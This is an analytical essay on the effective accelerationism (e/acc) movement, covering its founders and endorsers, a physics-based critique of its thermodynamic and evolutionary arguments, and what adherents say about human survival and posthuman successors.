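# Effective accelerationism on human survival: what its adherents say and what they build

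## Who the effective accelerationists are

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), is a movement whose adherents want companies and researchers to develop technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI), as fast as possible and with few restraints. It began on Twitter, now X, in May 2022, among a handful of people writing under pseudonyms. By the end of 2023, several well-known Silicon Valley investors supported it. Adherents generally believe that technological growth is the way to solve problems such as poverty and war, and that competing firms will handle the dangers of AI better than regulators will. Some of them, including the founder who became the movement's public face, have also written that intelligence does not have to remain biological. Critics have read such statements as accepting the end of humanity, while many adherents say they want more technology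 because it keeps people alive.

### The launch in May 2022

Four accounts launched e/acc: @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle. They published a newsletter post that May, and Beff Jezos (a play on Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon) introduced the movement on Twitter as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, the replies ranged from enthusiasm to bafflement, and Jezos has since admitted that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost" (a post meant mainly to provoke or amuse).

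diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023) is an informal transcript of a live audio discussion on Twitter in early 2023, in which the founders described how the movement began. bayeslord said they had been talking in such rooms at three or four in the morning, with five or ten people present, maybe twenty. Jezos recalled that they bonded over mocking effective altruists and AI safety advocates. Over a month or two they wrote down a set of beliefs that, in bayeslord's view, many people in technology already held but had no name for, and put "a joke label" on the result. They wrote little because they were busy and did not want to answer every critic at length. bayeslord thought the brevity had helped because it gave opponents less to attack. As a result, there are few founding texts to consult on what the movement believes, though there are a great many posts.

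The label is a parody of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. Jezos said in the same conversation that the group had "decided to troll them a bit", and he credited the name to "Zesty", presumably @zestular. Effective altruists were an obvious target because many of them rank human extinction caused by AI among the world's most urgent problems, and they had championed AI safety, the field that studies such dangers, for years before ChatGPT brought it to public attention.

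In e/acc slang, people who expect AI to end in catastrophe are "doomers", and people who want to slow its development are "decels", short for decelerationists. Fortune (2023) noted that people who would slow AI down for humanity's safety were a favourite target. The founders' quarrel with them is largely about power. bayeslord traced his alarm to a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the fragility of civilisation, which he read (loosely, as he admitted) as recommending world government, predictive policing and universal surveillance. Jezos borrowed a more general argument from evolutionary theory. He argued that a population adapts faster when its members vary more, and that anyone who wants a predictable system has to reduce that variation, which slows the system down. He concluded that deceleration and the pursuit of control are the same goal.

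That conclusion fits only some of the people he had in mind. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause work on anything more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk, whom Jezos had praised weeks earlier as a man who wanted to accelerate to the stars, was among the first signatories. The founders did not reject all safety work. Bayeslord wrote, "We think reliability engineering is valuable work," in a post complaining that people kept attributing the opposite view to e/acc, though he added that he wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". The musician Grimes, who moves in the same circles, warned the founders that their way of talking was frightening people and would lead to the regulation the founders feared.

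### Guillaume Verdon

Beff Jezos is Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist. He studied mathematics and physics at McGill University in Montreal, then finished a master's thesis on quantum fields at the University of Waterloo in 2017 and began doctoral research there. In December 2023 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had wanted to find the few equations that govern the universe and had worked on black holes, but lost faith in the project and decided that people should use machines to augment their own understanding (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, Lex Fridman Podcast). This took him into quantum machine learning, the attempt to run learning algorithms on computers that calculate with quantum-mechanical states. *TensorFlow Quantum* (2020), the main public record of this work, describes a software framework for such algorithms. He wrote the paper with Trevor McCourt, later his co-founder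 at Extropic, and many other colleagues. According to a speaker biography from the RAISE Summit conference, he led physics and AI research at X, the experimental laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet.

Towards the end of his time there, Verdon told Fridman, he came to think that he had been studying the very small and the very large and missing everything in between. At the scale of proteins, animals and economies, the physics that matters is thermodynamics, the study of heat and energy. In 2022 he founded Extropic under his own name to build AI hardware on thermodynamic principles. He also tried applying the same ideas to society as Jezos, a pseudonym that spared him from being accountable for every sentence. He was already used to secrecy from X, where staff could not discuss their projects even with other Google employees. By his own account, he left his job, sold his car, moved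 back in with his parents and bought about 100,000 dollars' worth of graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs.

Forbes identified Jezos as Verdon in an article of 1 December 2023. Its strongest evidence came from the National Center for Media Forensics at the University of Colorado Denver, which compared recordings of Jezos in Twitter Spaces with recordings of Verdon's talks and found that the voices matched. Verdon told Fridman that the reporters had also gone through filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and his private Facebook account, and that he learned how much they knew when they contacted his investors. Forbes said that publishing his identity was in the public interest. Verdon, whose account had just reached 50,000 followers, thought this was a poor reason and a threat to free speech, but he confirmed the identification, saying he felt cornered.

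Before that article, few people knew that Jezos and Verdon were the same man, so few could have compared what Jezos wrote about the future of humanity with what Verdon was building. Verdon said in December 2023 that bayeslord, another founder, was a different person and still anonymous. @creatine_cycle, also a founder, has since appeared under the first name Jayden as host of Members of Technical Staff, a podcast on San Francisco's technology scene. Its episode *Extropic Hardware Launch, with Gill Verdon* is an interview with Verdon on the day his company presented its chips.

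### The debt to Nick Land

The other half of the name comes from accelerationism, a theory that the British philosopher Nick Land and others developed at Warwick University in the 1990s, in a group called the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (Ccru). Jules Evans (2025) describes it as a nihilist version of Californian transhumanism that calls for speeding up "techno-capital", the joint growth of technology and markets, until it passes beyond the human. e/acc adopts the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, which Jezos and bayeslord (2022) credit to Land in a footnote to *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They are more hopeful than Land and have different values. They say they want consciousness to spread and civilisation to grow, and Verdon has described the movement as an antidote to despair. Philosophy for Life's *Accelerationism, amphetamine philosophy, and the Death Trip*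 tentatively suggests that Land hates the human condition and wants machines to replace consciousness altogether, whereas transhumanists worship intelligence. Vincent Lê's *The no-human future* (2026) also presents Land's vision as much darker than that of the "tech bros" who use his vocabulary. Land has nonetheless expressed support for e/acc.

### Endorsers

The movement's two best-known endorsers are Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist, and Garry Tan, the president of Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups. According to The New Atlantis, the movement also caught the attention of the software founders Chris Prucha and Ciaran Lee and the science investor Jim O'Neill. Some of these people endorsed it only by putting "e/acc" in a display name or profile. *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023), a hostile essay in Palladium, described such self-branding as a fashion in Silicon Valley's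 part of Twitter.

In October 2023 Andreessen published a 5,000-word manifesto, which Mother Jones treated as the culmination of the trend. But when he joined the founders in their Twitter Space earlier that year, he said he was not sure whether he was "a full effective accelerationist" and asked them to judge. He said the trouble with the past fifty years had been too little change, and that stagnation had cost people gains in welfare and turned politics into a fight over a fixed stock of wealth. "Nailed it," Jezos replied. Andreessen did not discuss thermodynamics or the replacement of biological life, and Jezos did not ask him about either.

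An adherent may be a founder, someone who calls himself e/acc, or a public figure who has only endorsed the movement, and these people do not necessarily share a view about human survival. The founders' newsletter is good evidence of what Verdon and bayeslord thought in 2022, but weak evidence of what an investor who added "e/acc" to his profile thinks.

### Successors and survival

Arguments about e/acc and extinction depend on a few terms that people often confuse. A posthuman successor is a non-biological intelligence that replaces humanity as the leading form of intelligent life. Successionism is the view that this replacement would be acceptable or good. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit writes that such ideologies present the replacement of humanity as some mixture of "desirable, heroic, or inevitable". He expects them to spread because they relieve the distress of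 thinking about AI risk.

Unaligned AI, by contrast, is AI whose goals are not reliably those its makers or users intend. The worry about it concerns engineering. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a pessimistic view that it calls the extinction doctrine. On this view, developers are not on course to learn how to control superintelligent systems before they build them, and nobody could regain control of such a system once it was pursuing goals incompatible with human interests. A developer devoted to humanity could build unaligned AI by mistake, while a successionist's system could in principle do exactly what he intended, even if he intended it to replace people.

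Attitudes to human survival differ as well, and at least four of them turn up in discussions of e/acc.

Hostility means wanting humans to be harmed or gone. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement of 1991, which openly called for human extinction as a good outcome. As its name indicates, the movement sought volunteers, so hostility in this sense need not involve violence.

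Indifference means giving no special weight to whether biological humans survive. The clearest example is in the *Notes*, where Jezos and bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". A substrate is the physical material a mind runs on, such as brain tissue or silicon. Someone who holds this view may wish people well but does not count it as a loss in itself if future minds are not human.

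The merger view is that humans will join with machines or live alongside them. Verdon told Fridman that in the most likely future, humans would "augment themselves with AI", with phones and wearable devices as early steps, and these augmented humans would coexist with AI that is not tied to biology.

On the human-benefit view, faster technology is the best way to keep humans alive and prosperous. Andreessen's complaint about stagnation is a clear example, because he regretted the lost human welfare.

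Optimists about AI use similar language for all of these views, which makes them easy to confuse. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments about AI risk, records five speakers who argued that superintelligent AI would help to save humanity from threats such as nuclear war and engineered pathogens, and four who argued that machines could carry life of earthly origin beyond the Earth. Both groups sound hopeful, but the second hope could be fulfilled with no humans left alive. Critics often confuse the views in the opposite direction. Palladium's essay infers that, if one takes the prospect of general, human-level AI seriously, e/acc aims to hasten humanity's "replacement and extinction". Adherents of the merger view would dispute this conclusion about where the programme would lead, and it does not show that anyone in the movement is hostile to people.

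Successionism does not correspond to a single attitude either. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that some successionists explicitly oppose human torment and destruction but are open to a future in which digital species replace humanity as we know it. The taxonomy of omnicidal futures, by contrast, includes people who would destroy humanity to give AI a fresh start. One person can also hold different attitudes at different times, or express different ones to different audiences. Verdon co-wrote the line about the biological substrate in July 2022 and expressed the merger view to Fridman about seventeen months later.

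Three of the attitudes suggest what a sincere holder would do with money and engineers. A hostile person would look for ways to harm people. Someone who expected a merger would work on devices that bring people and machines closer together, and a believer in human benefit would favour whatever seemed likely to make lives longer or richer. It is harder to predict what an indifferent person would build, since someone who gives humans no special weight has no particular reason to hurt them or to pay for their protection.

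## The argument from thermodynamics to posthuman successors

Jezos and bayeslord meant to derive their indifference to the biological substrate from physics. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, published in July 2022, is a list of short points that starts with the origin of life and moves through evolution, intelligence and markets to the spread of minds among the stars. They describe the points as "quickly put together" and do not mark which are premises and which are conclusions. Put in order, the argument runs roughly as follows.

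1. Life arose through dissipative adaptation, a process in which matter rearranges itself to draw energy from its surroundings and so to preserve and copy itself.
2. The universe therefore "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and turns it into more entropy (roughly, disorder).
3. Evolution is a special case of this, because many copies of an energy-consuming thing consume more than one does.
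4. Intelligence is the same process on a shorter timescale. It lets living things find patterns that help them to get resources, and beyond a certain scale it becomes conscious.
5. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. Capitalism moves resources to the ones that are useful to civilisation, so capitalism is also a form of intelligence.
6. Variation speeds up adaptation, so free markets will outdo central control in the long run.
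7. People should follow the "will of the universe" and help civilisation to grow larger and smarter and to capture more free energy.
8. Most free energy lies beyond the Earth, and intelligence will have to move to non-biological substrates to spread to the stars.
9. e/acc therefore has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

The list describes how the world works up to and including its claim about markets. The "will of the universe" adds a judgement about what people ought to want, and the conclusion about substrates depends on that judgement. Jezos and bayeslord write only that e/acc "aims to follow" this will, but Verdon has since been more explicit. In 2026 he said on Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, that e/acc was a framework built from physics for "describing what is good, what is moral from first principles". He intends the physics to support the ethics,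 so it is fair to ask whether it can.

### Crooks's relation

The word "exponentially" comes from a real theorem. Crooks (1999), in *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation*, considered systems that an outside force pushes away from equilibrium while they exchange heat with surroundings at a constant temperature. His example is a gas in a cylinder. In the forward process a piston moves in at a steady rate and compresses the gas. In the reverse process the gas starts at the smaller volume and the piston moves out at the same rate. The molecules move differently every time, so the work needed to compress the gas varies from run to run, and a physicist can only give the probability of each amount. In terms of work, the relation is:

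P_F(W) / P_R(−W) = exp[(W − ΔF) / kT]

W is the work that the piston does on the gas in one run. P_F(W) is the probability of that amount of work in the forward process, and P_R(−W) is the probability that the gas gives the same amount back in the reverse process. ΔF is the equilibrium free energy of the compressed gas minus that of the uncompressed gas. T is the temperature of the surroundings, k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperatures into energies, and exp means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power in the brackets. The difference W − ΔF is the dissipated work, which nobody can get back.

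Suppose that compressing the gas raises its free energy by 5 kT and that one run takes 15 kT of work. The other 10 kT is dissipated, so a compression that takes 15 kT is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more likely than an expansion that returns 15 kT. Ten kT is only about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules at body temperature. If the dissipated work doubles to 20 kT, the ratio rises to about 485 million. Everyday events dissipate trillions of times more, which is why nobody has seen a car's hot brakes cool down and push the car back up to speed.

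Physicists have good reason to trust the relation within its conditions. The system has to start in equilibrium, and its microscopic motions have to be reversible in a precise statistical sense. Crooks checked it on a computer model of a single particle hopping around a ring while the energy landscape moved beneath it, and it held exactly even for short runs in which the distribution of work looked erratic. *Comparison of work fluctuation relations* (2007) reports that experimenters had recently confirmed it as well. It also yields an earlier result about averages by Christopher Jarzynski, whose name Jezos and bayeslord attach to the theorem. (They call it a "fluctuation dissipation theorem", which is the name of a different and older result about systems near equilibrium.)

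### England's bound on self-replication

Jeremy England, a physicist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), applied this kind of reasoning to living things. England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, derived a lower limit on the heat that a system must give off when it copies itself. The derivation begins with two conditions, one bacterium in a flask of nutrients and, some time later, two bacteria in the same flask. Each condition covers an enormous number of microscopic arrangements. For any single step between two arrangements, the forward step is likelier than the backward one by a factor that grows exponentially with the heat released. England averaged over all the steps and found that the total entropy produced on the way from one bacterium to two must be at least the logarithm of the forward probability divided by the backward probability. For a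 population that grows steadily, this becomes:

Δs_tot ≥ ln(g / δ)

Δs_tot is the entropy produced, in units of k, when one replicator makes one copy. The growth rate g is the rate at which each replicator copies itself, and δ is the rate at which a replicator turns back into the exact ingredients it came from. A replicator that copies itself quickly and rarely breaks down has to produce more entropy per copy than a slow or fragile one.

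England's 2012 preprint of the same title works through some cases. One is a molecule of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, that other researchers had evolved in the laboratory to copy itself. It doubles in an hour and has a half-life of about four years, or 35,000 hours. The logarithm of 35,000 is 10.5, so this molecule is close to the worked example above. England calculated that copying it must release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole, and the reaction releases about 10. By his figures, DNA has a lifetime of about 30 million years, so the same reaction would have to release at least 16 kilocalories per mole, which is more than it can. He suggested that this might be why RNA came before DNA in the history of life. MIT News' *How quickly can a bacterium grow* reported the same idea and quoted him describing it as a way of getting "a little bit more of a handle" on early selection.

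England also estimated that the gut bacterium *E. coli* gives off less than three times the minimum heat for its growth rate and durability. The numbers changed before the paper appeared in print, where the ratio was closer to five. In either case, he was struck by how little the bacterium wastes.

England's result is hard to square with the way Jezos and bayeslord use it. They write that having more entities that turn free energy into entropy faster is "more optimal" thermodynamically. But England derived the minimum heat that replication must release, which doesn't imply that releasing more is better. In his example, RNA has the advantage over DNA because it can copy itself while releasing less heat. Jezos and bayeslord are right that a successful replicator will multiply and use a great deal of energy in total, but they treat that consumption as the cause of its success rather than the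 result.

*Biology and Nonequilibrium* (2015) rederived the relation behind the bound by a different route, which supports the general mathematics. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepts that mathematics but argues that it places no real limit on how fast replicators grow and die. The exact reverse of copying is "uncopying", in which two replicators meet and one turns the other back into raw ingredients. Uncopying needs a pair, so its rate rises with the square of the population, and δ cannot be a fixed rate for each individual. If most replicators instead disappeared by falling back into their ingredients unaided, the same thermodynamic accounting would require most new ones to form unaided too, and the system would no longer be replicating itself.

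Real organisms die in other ways, by breaking down into waste, and the speed of that process has no fixed relation to the energy used in copying. Kolchinsky put the observed death rate of *E. coli*, about five in 10,000 per generation, into England's formula and got a minimum of 7.6 kT per division. A cell gets more than that from a single molecule of its chemical fuel. England's own estimate of what the bacterium produces is about 330 billion kT, so far above the limit that the limit constrains nothing. The Journal of Chemical Physics published both England's paper and Kolchinsky's critique, and anyone who wants to base a philosophy of history on the limit now has to answer that critique.

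### Dissipative adaptation as a hypothesis

The *Notes* rely less on this bound than on England's broader hypothesis of dissipative adaptation, which holds that matter under a steady outside drive, such as light or vibration, tends to settle into arrangements that have absorbed and dissipated energy well. The proposed mechanism works like a ratchet, in that the drive pushes the system over a barrier into a new arrangement and the energy escapes as heat. To go back, the system would need an equally large push in the other direction, which is unlikely to come. After many such pushes, the system will probably be in an arrangement that it reached by absorbing a lot of work.

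*Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014) makes the general prediction that matter will get better at absorbing energy whether or not anything in the system can copy itself or pass on traits. The paper concedes that it "remains quite a mystery" how this could happen without reproduction and natural selection. It also describes the resulting arrangements as fitted to a particular drive in a particular environment, and does not predict a general trend towards larger or cleverer systems.

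The evidence so far is encouraging on a small scale. According to *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021), theorists and experimenters have found examples in a range of systems. The paper extends the idea to a simple quantum system with three energy levels, where the best-organised state was the one that had absorbed the most work. *Quantum dissipative adaptation with cascaded photons* (2023) still calls the idea a hypothesis and asks whether it is "truly a general principle". *Energetics of self-organization in a dissipative two-site quantum system* (2025) notes an experimental confirmation in self-organising biomolecules, but finds that in its own model the best self-organisation does not always require the most work. Jezos and bayeslord treat the idea as established for galaxies and stock exchanges, although physicists are still working out its limits for single atoms and pulses of light.

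Verdon still makes the larger claim. He told Hsu that the arrow of progress is tied to "the generalized second law of thermodynamics" and is therefore inevitable. The phrase seems to refer to England's extension of the second law, the rule that total entropy does not decrease. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) notes that some people think this extension unnecessary, because ordinary thermodynamics already covers systems that exchange energy with their surroundings. Verdon also said that he hoped to formalise his ideas in peer-reviewed papers with colleagues from the school of Karl Friston, a neuroscientist who describes living things as systems that predict their environment in order to persist, so four years after the *Notes*, the derivation meant to support them was still to come.

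Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) mostly agrees with the *Notes* about the "will of the universe" and about leaving biology behind, but suggests that explaining how life and consciousness emerge will require new physics, "perhaps very different from today's".

### Why the relation does not rank futures

Even if every physical result cited in the *Notes* were secure, Crooks's relation would not by itself establish the claim about favoured futures. The relation compares a process with its reversal, but determining which of two futures is likelier requires comparing two different processes, both running forwards.

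Suppose a system could undergo either of two changes over the next hour. Change A always dissipates 10 kT and has a 90 per cent chance of happening, while change B always dissipates 20 kT and has a 0.1 per cent chance. This is consistent with the physics as long as A is 22,000 times likelier than its own reversal and B is 485 million times likelier than its own. A is 900 times likelier to occur than B, even though B dissipates twice as much.

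Dividing one relation by the other shows where the extra information has to come from:

P(A) / P(B) = [P(A reversed) / P(B reversed)] × exp[(D_A − D_B) / kT]

D_A and D_B are the amounts the two changes dissipate. The exponential term favours the change that dissipates more, which is presumably what Jezos and bayeslord had in mind. The term in square brackets depends on how easily each change can happen, including the barriers in its way, and it can be far larger. In the example it is about 20 million in A's favour, which outweighs the exponential term's factor of 22,000 in B's favour. Similarly, a log in a shed would dissipate a great deal of energy if it burned, but it can sit there for decades if nothing lights it.

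England's hypothesis is meant to fill this gap. According to *Quantum dissipative adaptation with cascaded photons*, the work a drive performs "can dominate" the probabilities of the different outcomes. Whether it does depends on the system, and someone has to measure or calculate it each time. Nobody has a list of the barriers between the present and every possible civilisation, so we can't conclude from the hypothesis that a future with more intelligence is exponentially more likely than one with less.

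The physics also doesn't single out intelligence, since fires and storms dissipate energy without it. If the universe wanted anything in the sense of the *Notes*, a planet that burned through its fuel quickly and died might serve as well as one that colonised the galaxy. Verdon's more recent formulation partly addresses this problem. He told Hsu that he wants to maximise the "coherence time" of civilisation, meaning roughly how long it can keep itself going, which would rule out burning through the fuel quickly. But persistence and dissipation are different goals, and the exponential in Crooks's relation gives no reason to prefer persistence.

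### Fisher's theorem and the market

The case for free markets relies on a theorem from population genetics that Ronald Fisher, a British statistician and geneticist, published in 1930. In a common modern form, the gain in average fitness from one generation of natural selection equals the additive genetic variance in fitness divided by the average fitness. Fitness here means the number of surviving offspring, and additive genetic variance is the part of the differences between individuals that parents reliably pass on.

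Suppose half the cells in a colony of bacteria leave 1.0 descendants each and half leave 1.2. The average is 1.1 and the variance is 0.01. In the next generation the fitter type makes up about 55 per cent of the colony, and the average rises by 0.009, which is the variance divided by the original average. If the two types had left 0.8 and 1.4, with the same average, both the variance and the gain would have been nine times as large. Jezos's argument from variation is sound up to this point.

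Jezos and bayeslord state the theorem for "any collection of organisms", omit the words "additive genetic", and then apply it to companies. The omission matters because differences that come from luck contribute nothing to the next generation, however large they are. Companies do not have offspring in the required sense. A company may prosper because of a subsidy or a fortunate location, and its imitators may copy the wrong things. An economist could try to rebuild the theorem with business practices in place of genes, but would have to show that the practices pass from firm to firm faithfully enough for selection to work on them. Even if selection did favour some companies, their growth would not show that they had been useful to civilisation. An oil company, for example, can grow by leaving other people to pay for its pollution.

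The *Notes* contain a better argument for markets. Regulators work with simplified models of a system they can only partly observe, information gets worse as it travels up a hierarchy, and a corrupt person at the top can do damage everywhere. These are serious points about government, but they concern people and institutions and do not depend on Fisher's or England's work.

In reply to the argument from variance, Hsu suggested that people who worry about AI would accept as much variation as they could get, provided that somebody kept the risk of the very worst outcomes for humans as low as possible. Verdon answered on Manifold that "you can't make that trade", because disruptive innovations also come from the extremes of the distribution, and removing the extremes freezes the system as it is. This may be true of some regulations, but it is too strong as a general rule. A country can forbid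 the sale of untested drugs and still invent new ones. Fisher's theorem does not help Verdon here either, because it describes a population that has a next generation, and the people Hsu was speaking for worry that humans will not have one.

### From what happens to what is good

Even if all of the science were correct and the universe did favour larger and more intelligent civilisations, it would not follow that anyone ought to help. The philosopher David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that writers on morals tend to move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. Appealing to the "will of the universe" is a step of this kind. Jezos and bayeslord put the phrase in quotation marks, which suggests that they did not mean it literally. But without a will, the universe has only a tendency, and people often resist tendencies.

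A reader who commented beneath the *Notes* illustrated the point with a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines, on the ground that the universe wills her body's nitrogen and phosphorus to return to the ecosystem. Even if his chemistry is right, it does not justify refusing treatment. Another reader defended Jezos and bayeslord by saying that they think life is worth expanding, and do not want to let things happen merely because they tend to happen. That defence is reasonable, but it gives up the attempt to derive values from thermodynamics. Someone who starts by valuing life already has a moral premise and needs thermodynamics only to work out how to act on it.

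Verdon also told Hsu that free energy capture is a better measure of progress than happiness because it is objective. Pleasure and pain, on his account, are only the body's noisy estimates of its chances of persisting, and physics contains no quantity called suffering. One can instead measure a civilisation's progress on the Kardashev scale, a logarithmic scale of how much energy it commands. But a quantity can be objective without being valuable. A civilisation's mass is also objective, and nobody proposes to maximise it. Verdon went on to say that people should avoid causing "unnecessary suffering" on the way to the future, which is hard to understand if suffering is only a noisy estimate of something else.

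Verdon's other reply, which he sums up as "accelerate or die", is an appeal to self-interest. He argues that those who adapt will have a place in the future and those who stand still will fade out, so anyone who wants a place should speed up. An argument of this form can be valid because it starts from something the listener already wants, but what follows depends on what that is. Someone who wants intelligence of any kind to continue may find his advice persuasive, but someone who wants her grandchildren to survive has to ask whether acceleration makes that more likely. That is an empirical question about AI, which a theorem in thermodynamics can't settle.

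Verdon said in the same interview that nobody has the power to stop progress, but also that his opponents might bring about a totalitarian world government that would stifle it. If progress is unstoppable, e/acc has little to do, but if people can stop it, then it is at most a tendency and they have to decide whether they want it. Verdon could reply that the destination is fixed and that only the speed and the suffering along the way are open. He told Hsu's listeners something close to that when he said that things tend to improve over a long enough time, with fluctuations. But a fluctuation could outlast everyone now alive, and Crooks's relation does not determine how long one may last.

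### Zombies and a single winner

Jezos and bayeslord recognized that a universe full of machines might have nobody in it to enjoy the result. They reply briefly in the *Notes* that there is no need to worry about "zombie" forms of intelligence, which act intelligently but have no experiences, because these will be at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage" compared with conscious ones.

If this sentence is wrong, the "light of consciousness" that they want to carry to the stars could go out on the way, and civilisation would keep growing without benefit to anybody. Yet they offer no proof and do not say what the disadvantage would be. The nearest thing to support is an earlier point in the list, that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain threshold of scale. If that were true, highly capable zombies could not exist, and the claim about their disadvantage would be unnecessary.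 If it is false, the disadvantage needs an explanation, and the opposite is just as easy to imagine. Consciousness might use energy, in which case a machine that did the same work without it would use less and, by the standard of free energy capture, ought to win. Verdon told Hsu in 2026 that whether machines are conscious was only then getting close to a serious debate, so he could hardly have known four years earlier which kind of machine evolution would favour.

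Competition raises a related problem, because selection uses up the variation it works on. In the colony whose two types leave 1.0 and 1.2 descendants, the fitter type makes up more than 99.9 per cent of the cells after 50 generations, if nothing else intervenes. Almost no variance then remains, so there is almost no scope for further improvement. In July 2026 roon, who works at OpenAI and posts under that name, made a similar objection to Verdon, that one efficient replicator could take nearly all the available energy. The objection is strong because it uses e/acc's own standard. A civilisation's place on the Kardashev scale depends on the total energy it captures, which would be the same whether a billion kinds of mind shared the energy or copies of one kind used it all.

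Verdon clearly does not want that outcome. In his interview with Hsu, he gave several arguments against a single dominant AI. He said that a system with one controlling centre fails if somebody corrupts the centre, while a system of many cells can lose one and regrow. Even a very intelligent controller can take only a limited number of samples of its environment. And a party with far more capable AI than its neighbours could predict and dominate them, so he wants developers to spread AI widely, chiefly through open-source software.

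The points about fragility and limited sampling give some reason to expect that a monopolist would eventually make mistakes and lose ground. They do not show that it would lose before it had displaced everyone else, or that its successor would be any less greedy. The point about domination is instead a claim that it is bad for one party to control all the others. Many people believe this, but it cannot be derived from the total energy captured. Verdon compared the contest between genes and ideas to "a big Petri dish" in which everything tries to take over territory, but several colonies usually survive in a Petri dish only if someone keeps them apart.

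### What the argument would license

If the argument worked, it would support little more than the conclusion Jezos and bayeslord drew, which is indifference to substrate. Free energy and intelligence would count, and the material intelligence runs on would matter only as a means. The premises include no claim that humans are bad and no reason to harm them. Indifference can even favour biology, which by Verdon's own criterion would deserve to win wherever it was the more efficient material. He pointed out to Hsu that a brilliant human brain runs on about 20 watts, orders of magnitude less than a leading AI model needs, and called the biological substrate "totally underexplored".

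The *Notes* support this conclusion with two comparisons. They predict that people will one day look back on attachment to the human form as they now look back on the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth, and they argue that humans would never have existed if earlier species had feared every new branch of the evolutionary tree. The comparison with astronomy fails because geocentrism was a mistaken belief about where things are. People can care especially about human beings without believing that humans are at the centre of anything, just as parents can put their own children first without thinking them the most important children in the world. The point about branches is correct as history, but a new branch does not require the old one to die, and the *Notes* left open the future of the people already living.

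The premises include no duty to protect people, though. If a city and a data centre each needed all the power from the same station, a person who followed the argument strictly would give it to whichever would do more for the growth of intelligence, and would not count the residents' needs as a separate reason to supply the city.

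## What adherents say about human survival

The *Notes* do not say what would happen to the people already alive. Verdon has since answered differently worded versions of that question several times in interviews, and other adherents have answered it too. Their answers express indifference, the merger view and the human-benefit view. Nobody quoted below expresses hostility.

### The newsletter posts of 2022

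In a 2022 newsletter post, the founders promised "unthinkable next-generation lifeforms". The phrase could mean improved humans or conscious computers, and it leaves unclear whether present lifeforms would still exist. In *E/acc rising*, Santiago Cortés quotes claims from what she calls the movement's "manifesto" that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped" and that "going back is not an ...". These are predictions about technology, and if they express any attitude to survival, it is indifference, since the founders welcome new kinds of life without requiring that the old kinds last.

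Jezos and bayeslord were more definite in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, published on 10 July 2022. They disclaim allegiance to biology and write that "Parts of e/acc (e.g. Beff) consider ourselves post-humanists". A transhumanist wants to improve human beings through technology, while a posthumanist, as they use the word, expects intelligence to leave the human form behind. They call an exclusive focus on transhumanism "awfully anthropocentric", and say that staying "perpetually anchored to the human form" is counter-productive for anyone who wants more intelligence in the universe. They recommend that people who want civilisation to grow work directly on the technologies that will move intelligence to non-biological substrates. This is indifference in the strict sense, because they value intelligence and consciousness and regard the human body as a restriction on them.

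The wording commits Jezos further than bayeslord, who signed the document but is not named in it as a posthumanist. On survival, the *Notes* warn that keeping humanity and civilisation "in a static equilibrium" is "a recipe for catastrophic failure", but they do not say who would be in danger.

Another post from the newsletter, *What the F\* is e/acc?*, lists four goals that, read alone, would suggest e/acc is a movement to benefit humans: to harness more energy, to increase "human flourishing" through policies that favour population and economic growth, to create artificial general intelligence, and to develop space travel "so that humanity can spread beyond the earth". On his podcast, Lex Fridman later read the list to Verdon. The two posts are compatible, because someone who cares only about the growth of intelligence may still want more people, since people are intelligent. The posts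 would conflict only if promoting growth did not also promote human flourishing, and neither discusses such a case.

### bayeslord

bayeslord has left a thinner record. While both men were still anonymous, he and Jezos debated AI safety with the commentator Nathan Labenz in Moment of Zen's *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate*. The episode has sections on transhumanism, on why AI safety is "the wrong frame" and on "Equanimity amidst the singularity", the singularity being a supposed point at which technology changes too fast for people to follow. Equanimity suits someone who is indifferent to the outcome, but it also suits someone who is confident that the outcome will be good.

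His other statements suggest that he values human benefit. The prospect of world government and universal surveillance in Bostrom's paper alarmed him. Both harm the people living under them, so he would have had less reason to mind if he gave no weight to human beings. But his signature on the *Notes* is the only direct evidence of his view on substrates.

### Andreessen's case from human benefit

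Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. He admired the founders but argued from different premises. According to the magazine Reason, he called Jezos a "patron saint of techno-optimism". He wrote that AI could save lives in medicine and elsewhere, that slowing it down would cost lives, and that deaths a suppressed AI would have prevented were "a form of murder". He thought the world's population could grow to 50 billion or more. He suggested that the techno-capital machine, a term he took from Land, might be "the most pro-human thing there is". He also wrote, in a line quoted by Mother Jones, that "technological innovation in a market system is inherently philanthropic".

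All of this belongs to the human-benefit view. Andreessen counts human deaths as a harm of delay, which makes sense only if he gives human survival special weight.

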